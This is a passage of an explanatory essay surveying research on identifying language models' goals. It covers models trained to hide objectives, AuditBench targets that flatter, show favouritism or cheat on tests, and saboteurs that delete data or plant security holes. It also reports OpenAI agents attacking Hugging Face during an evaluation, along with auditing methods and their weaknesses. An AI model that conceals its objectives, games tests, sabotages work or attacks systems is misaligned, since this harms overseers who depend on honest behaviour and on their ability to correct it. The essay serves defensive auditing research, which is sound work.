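The source of the objective was harder to establish. Telling Gemma to maximise returns made it 12 points more inclined to hide the information when hiding it protected the profits, and 3 points more inclined when hiding it would lose them. A model that had adopted the stated objective should have become less inclined to hide the information in the second case. This result is tentative, because his checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell short of his own standard. Giving the models a strategy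 for concealment as well as a motive had a much larger effect, of 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with a motive alone.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is a model's own, since it could have come from the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software. This standard may be too high. A goal that came from training could persist across different prompts, and its outside origin would then matter little for predicting behaviour. It is more useful to distinguish goals that come from the prompt from those that come from training, because a goal that exists only in the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes. The aversion to tedious work passes this test fairly well, since nothing in Wang and colleagues' prompts gave the models a reason to prefer short lists of words.

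During an evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored, not to steal answer keys. Shkolnikov sees the incident as strong evidence of the models' capability and of a risk to human control, but not of malicious goals, because the task prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the agents working on it. The agents may have wanted to understand the scoring as a means to that objective, or as a more general goal acquired in training. Investigators could test this by giving similar agents unscored tasks in a secure simulation and checking whether they still look for a scorer.

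## Tests on models whose trained-in objective is known

Because there is no answer key for language models' goals, some researchers train an objective into a model themselves and ask people or programs to identify it without being told what it is. The researchers can then mark each answer right or wrong and count how often a method succeeds.

The answer key records only the objective the researchers trained the model towards, and the model may have learned a different one. CoinRun agents, for example, were trained to get a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. An investigator who correctly described such a model's goal could still be marked wrong.

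### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from this work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model has learned to hide its objective when it answers as an assistant, but may reveal it when it writes as the user.

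A team can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used an automated investigator, a language model that could talk to the target, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The investigator found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the target's internal activity mattered most for success. In one example, the investigator suspected from this activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the target.

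These rates may be too high for other targets, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator.

Anthropic built a second agent that writes a test for a behaviour the researchers name. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two agents had different tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that testing for a candidate behaviour is much easier than thinking of it.

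### AuditBench

Comparing methods requires more than one hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 target models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to play a fictional AI system with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One target flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

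Each behaviour has four target models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The researchers planted the behaviour with either 3,000 example conversations that show it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To discourage confessions, they trained the model on answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and in the stronger version they also penalised answers that confessed.

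The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target, and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. This scoring rule is generous, since a list of ten common faults written without any investigation would probably include flattery.

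| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unusual prompts that the investigator writes itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Making the target continue plain text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
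| Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked mainly on targets that had learned from documents. Having the target continue plain text exposed 87% of those with the weaker training against confession and 83% of those with the stronger. This may have worked so well because the training documents were also plain text, so a target that continues a document may partly repeat what it learned. For targets that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

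Tools that examine or alter the target's internals followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest targets but lowered it by nearly 4 points on targets with the stronger training against confession.

One behaviour, favouritism, depends on who is asking, and an investigator who only chats with the target will rarely think of claiming to work at Anthropic. A tool that has the target write the user's messages helped, because the target invented users who said they worked there. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on targets with the weaker training against confession.

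Often the tool produced good evidence but the investigator still missed the answer. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. Its internals showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and never checked for the cheat. Another target becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Pushing targets towards honesty hurt the investigation because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

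Failure to find a behaviour could also mean that the target barely has it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every target shows its behaviour more than the original Llama model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test, with criteria set in advance, to 13 smaller AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to lie above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, and the paper's detection method, which retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven. Excluding the other six made it more certain that each remaining model had its intended behaviour, but it also removed the weakest behaviours, which are probably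 the hardest to find.

### A blind test with saboteurs

An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing in this situation with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless.

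To make each saboteur, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage its work and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained a new model on what remained, so the new model saw examples of sabotage without the stated reason for it. They also trained one of the three saboteurs on documents about a world in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

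An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 attempts on average. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one.

The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor nearly always flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them, because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An investigator should therefore read the extreme cases as well as the averages.

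The saboteurs made no effort to hide, and the auditor had to recognise sabotage but not explain it. He missed a piece of evidence that bears more directly on goals. When the researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to put security holes in Anthropic's code. It had apparently learned this purpose from examples that no longer stated it.

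### Recovering a language model's reward

In the audits above, auditors had to describe the model's objective in words. Two related studies instead used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward from which small language models had learned to write less toxic text. That reward came from a program that detects toxicity, so the researchers knew it exactly.

The evidence consists of pairs of continuations of the same prompt. The trained model wrote o⁺, and the model before this training wrote o⁻. The recovered reward is again a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where the features φ come from a language model's internal representation of the text.

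In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) looked for weights θ that give o⁺ a higher reward than o⁻, using Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. The true reward was slightly less accurate, so these figures measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the true reward. When the original training had gone badly and the model produced a mix of toxic and non-toxic text, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, which is chance level. The method recovers the objective reflected in the model's behaviour, which may differ from the one its trainers intended.

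They also used each recovered reward to train a fresh copy of the model.

| Probability of toxic output | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The results from the smaller model are better evidence, because training on the true reward hardly changed the larger model. A recovered reward that also had little effect on the larger model would have looked just as successful.

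Several different rewards fitted equally well, as the theory predicts. Eight versions from a single run had similar accuracy, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because the versions could represent different human preferences, but it leaves an investigator unsure which reward a particular model was trained on.

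Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measure the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over θ. They assume that

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

This is the exponential choice rule for two options, with α in place of β. Every weight starts with the same bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The data are divided into five rounds, and each round's result becomes the prior for the next.

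The recovered reward picked out the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. For models trained to be helpful instead, the figure was about 73%. The toxicity figures may be close to the best possible, because the untrained models wrote toxic text in only about 12–26% of cases, even on high-risk prompts, so in most pairs neither text is likely to be toxic.

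Bou and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the logarithm of the product of all the weights' variances. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this was −196 after one round and −897 after five. The drop is spread over many weights. If there are 2,048, the width of this model's internal states, each weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16% on average. A narrower distribution is also not necessarily centred on the right answer, and accuracy on pairs didn't improve (76% after one round and 75% after five).

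Retraining revealed errors in the first-round reward that its accuracy on the original pairs had not, because training pushes a model towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike any in those pairs. A model trained on that reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, although this doesn't establish that any of them is the true reward.

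The estimated variance of the reward was useful as a warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, it distinguished the altered cases far better than a toxicity score did. But variance in a weighted sum tends to rise with distance from the training data, so high variance shows that a text is unfamiliar without showing that the model has a different goal on that text.

In both studies, the researchers also had advantages that an ordinary investigator may lack. They knew that the objective concerned toxicity or helpfulness, chose prompts that would reveal it, and could compare the model with the version from before the training.

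### Which goal the training produces

Even someone who knows every reward a system received may not know which goal it acquired. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simple agents in mazes instead of language models. In the basic set-up, each maze contained one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and the agent earned a reward for reaching it. An agent that pursued red things, crosses, or any object would earn the same reward.

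Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. When each object was given a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach first more often in 90% of the remaining pairs.

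The agents generally valued shape more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the agent valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

To predict these preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young treat an object's value v as the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises v until it reaches a target, 1/τ. Each feature has a hidden weight in w, and a matrix S, fitted to data from many agents, says how strongly the features affect learning. If φ lists the object's features, training changes the weights by approximately

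w_new = w + (1/τ − v) Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|², where v = φ · Sw

Suppose the target is 5, all weights start at zero, S is 2 for crosses and 1 for each colour, and training on one feature doesn't affect the others. An agent trains first on red crosses and then on black ones.

| Feature | Value after red crosses | Value after black crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4.8 |
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 0.2 |

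When the second stage starts, a black cross is already worth 4, so only 1 unit is left to learn, and most of it goes to the shape. Nothing in this stage reduces the value of red. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5.8 and a black cross at 5.0, so when it goes to one of the two, it picks the red one about 69% of the time. An answer key that listed only the latest objective would omit this preference for red.

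The method used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and predicted their preferences better than several alternatives, including one that used only the last training stage. It also worked on agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order usually mattered less than which objects the agent had trained on.

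The preference for shape probably comes from the type of neural network. Brown and Young tested only one type, in one kind of maze, with one run per training sequence, so the specific rule may not carry over to language models. But language models also go through several stages of training, so an investigator should look at the earlier stages as well as the last.

### What each kind of access adds

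Conversation is enough to detect behaviour that appears in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but may fail when a model is concealing something. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Training data can reveal an objective almost directly if some of the documents describe it, as they do for half the AuditBench targets. None of AuditBench's tools searched the training data, so AuditBench can't show how much such a search would add. If no document describes the objective, as with the maze agents, the investigator also needs some idea of how training shapes preferences.

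The results on internals seem to conflict, since examining them was key in Anthropic's game but often useless in AuditBench. The investigators and targets differed, and AuditBench shows that a tool can help with one kind of target and hinder with another. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) had more success. It planted three odd objectives, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in models from two families. The method sets aside the internal activity that a panel of reference models can account for and looks for features in the rest. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared conversations in which the model pursued the objective with others in which it didn't, and anyone reading the first set would have noticed the model promoting the dessert. This is good evidence that investigators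 can use internals to identify an objective once they know which conversations reveal it, but not that they can find it without knowing that.

Inferring a planted objective is probably easier in most respects than inferring one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas an objective that develops over a long and varied training process may leave more diffuse traces. The AuditBench investigator also knew there was something to find. However, a model whose objective arises by itself may not have been trained to conceal it, which would make the objective easier to detect.

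Many of the planted behaviours are more like habits than goals. A model that flatters everyone may want to please people, or it may only have learned a style, and AuditBench gives an investigator credit for describing the behaviour in either case. To find out whether the flattery serves a further purpose, the investigator would have to change what it leads to and see whether the model keeps flattering.

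Audits have also found some behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's automated testing agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, identified a tendency in Claude 4 that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Nobody knows what the agent missed, because there is no complete list of unplanted behaviours to check its findings against.

The maze experiments suggest a more realistic test. Researchers could train language models on several ordinary objectives in succession, measure the resulting preferences directly, and then ask investigators who haven't seen those measurements to infer the models' goals. The researchers would then check the answers against goals that the models acquired without anyone writing them into the training data.
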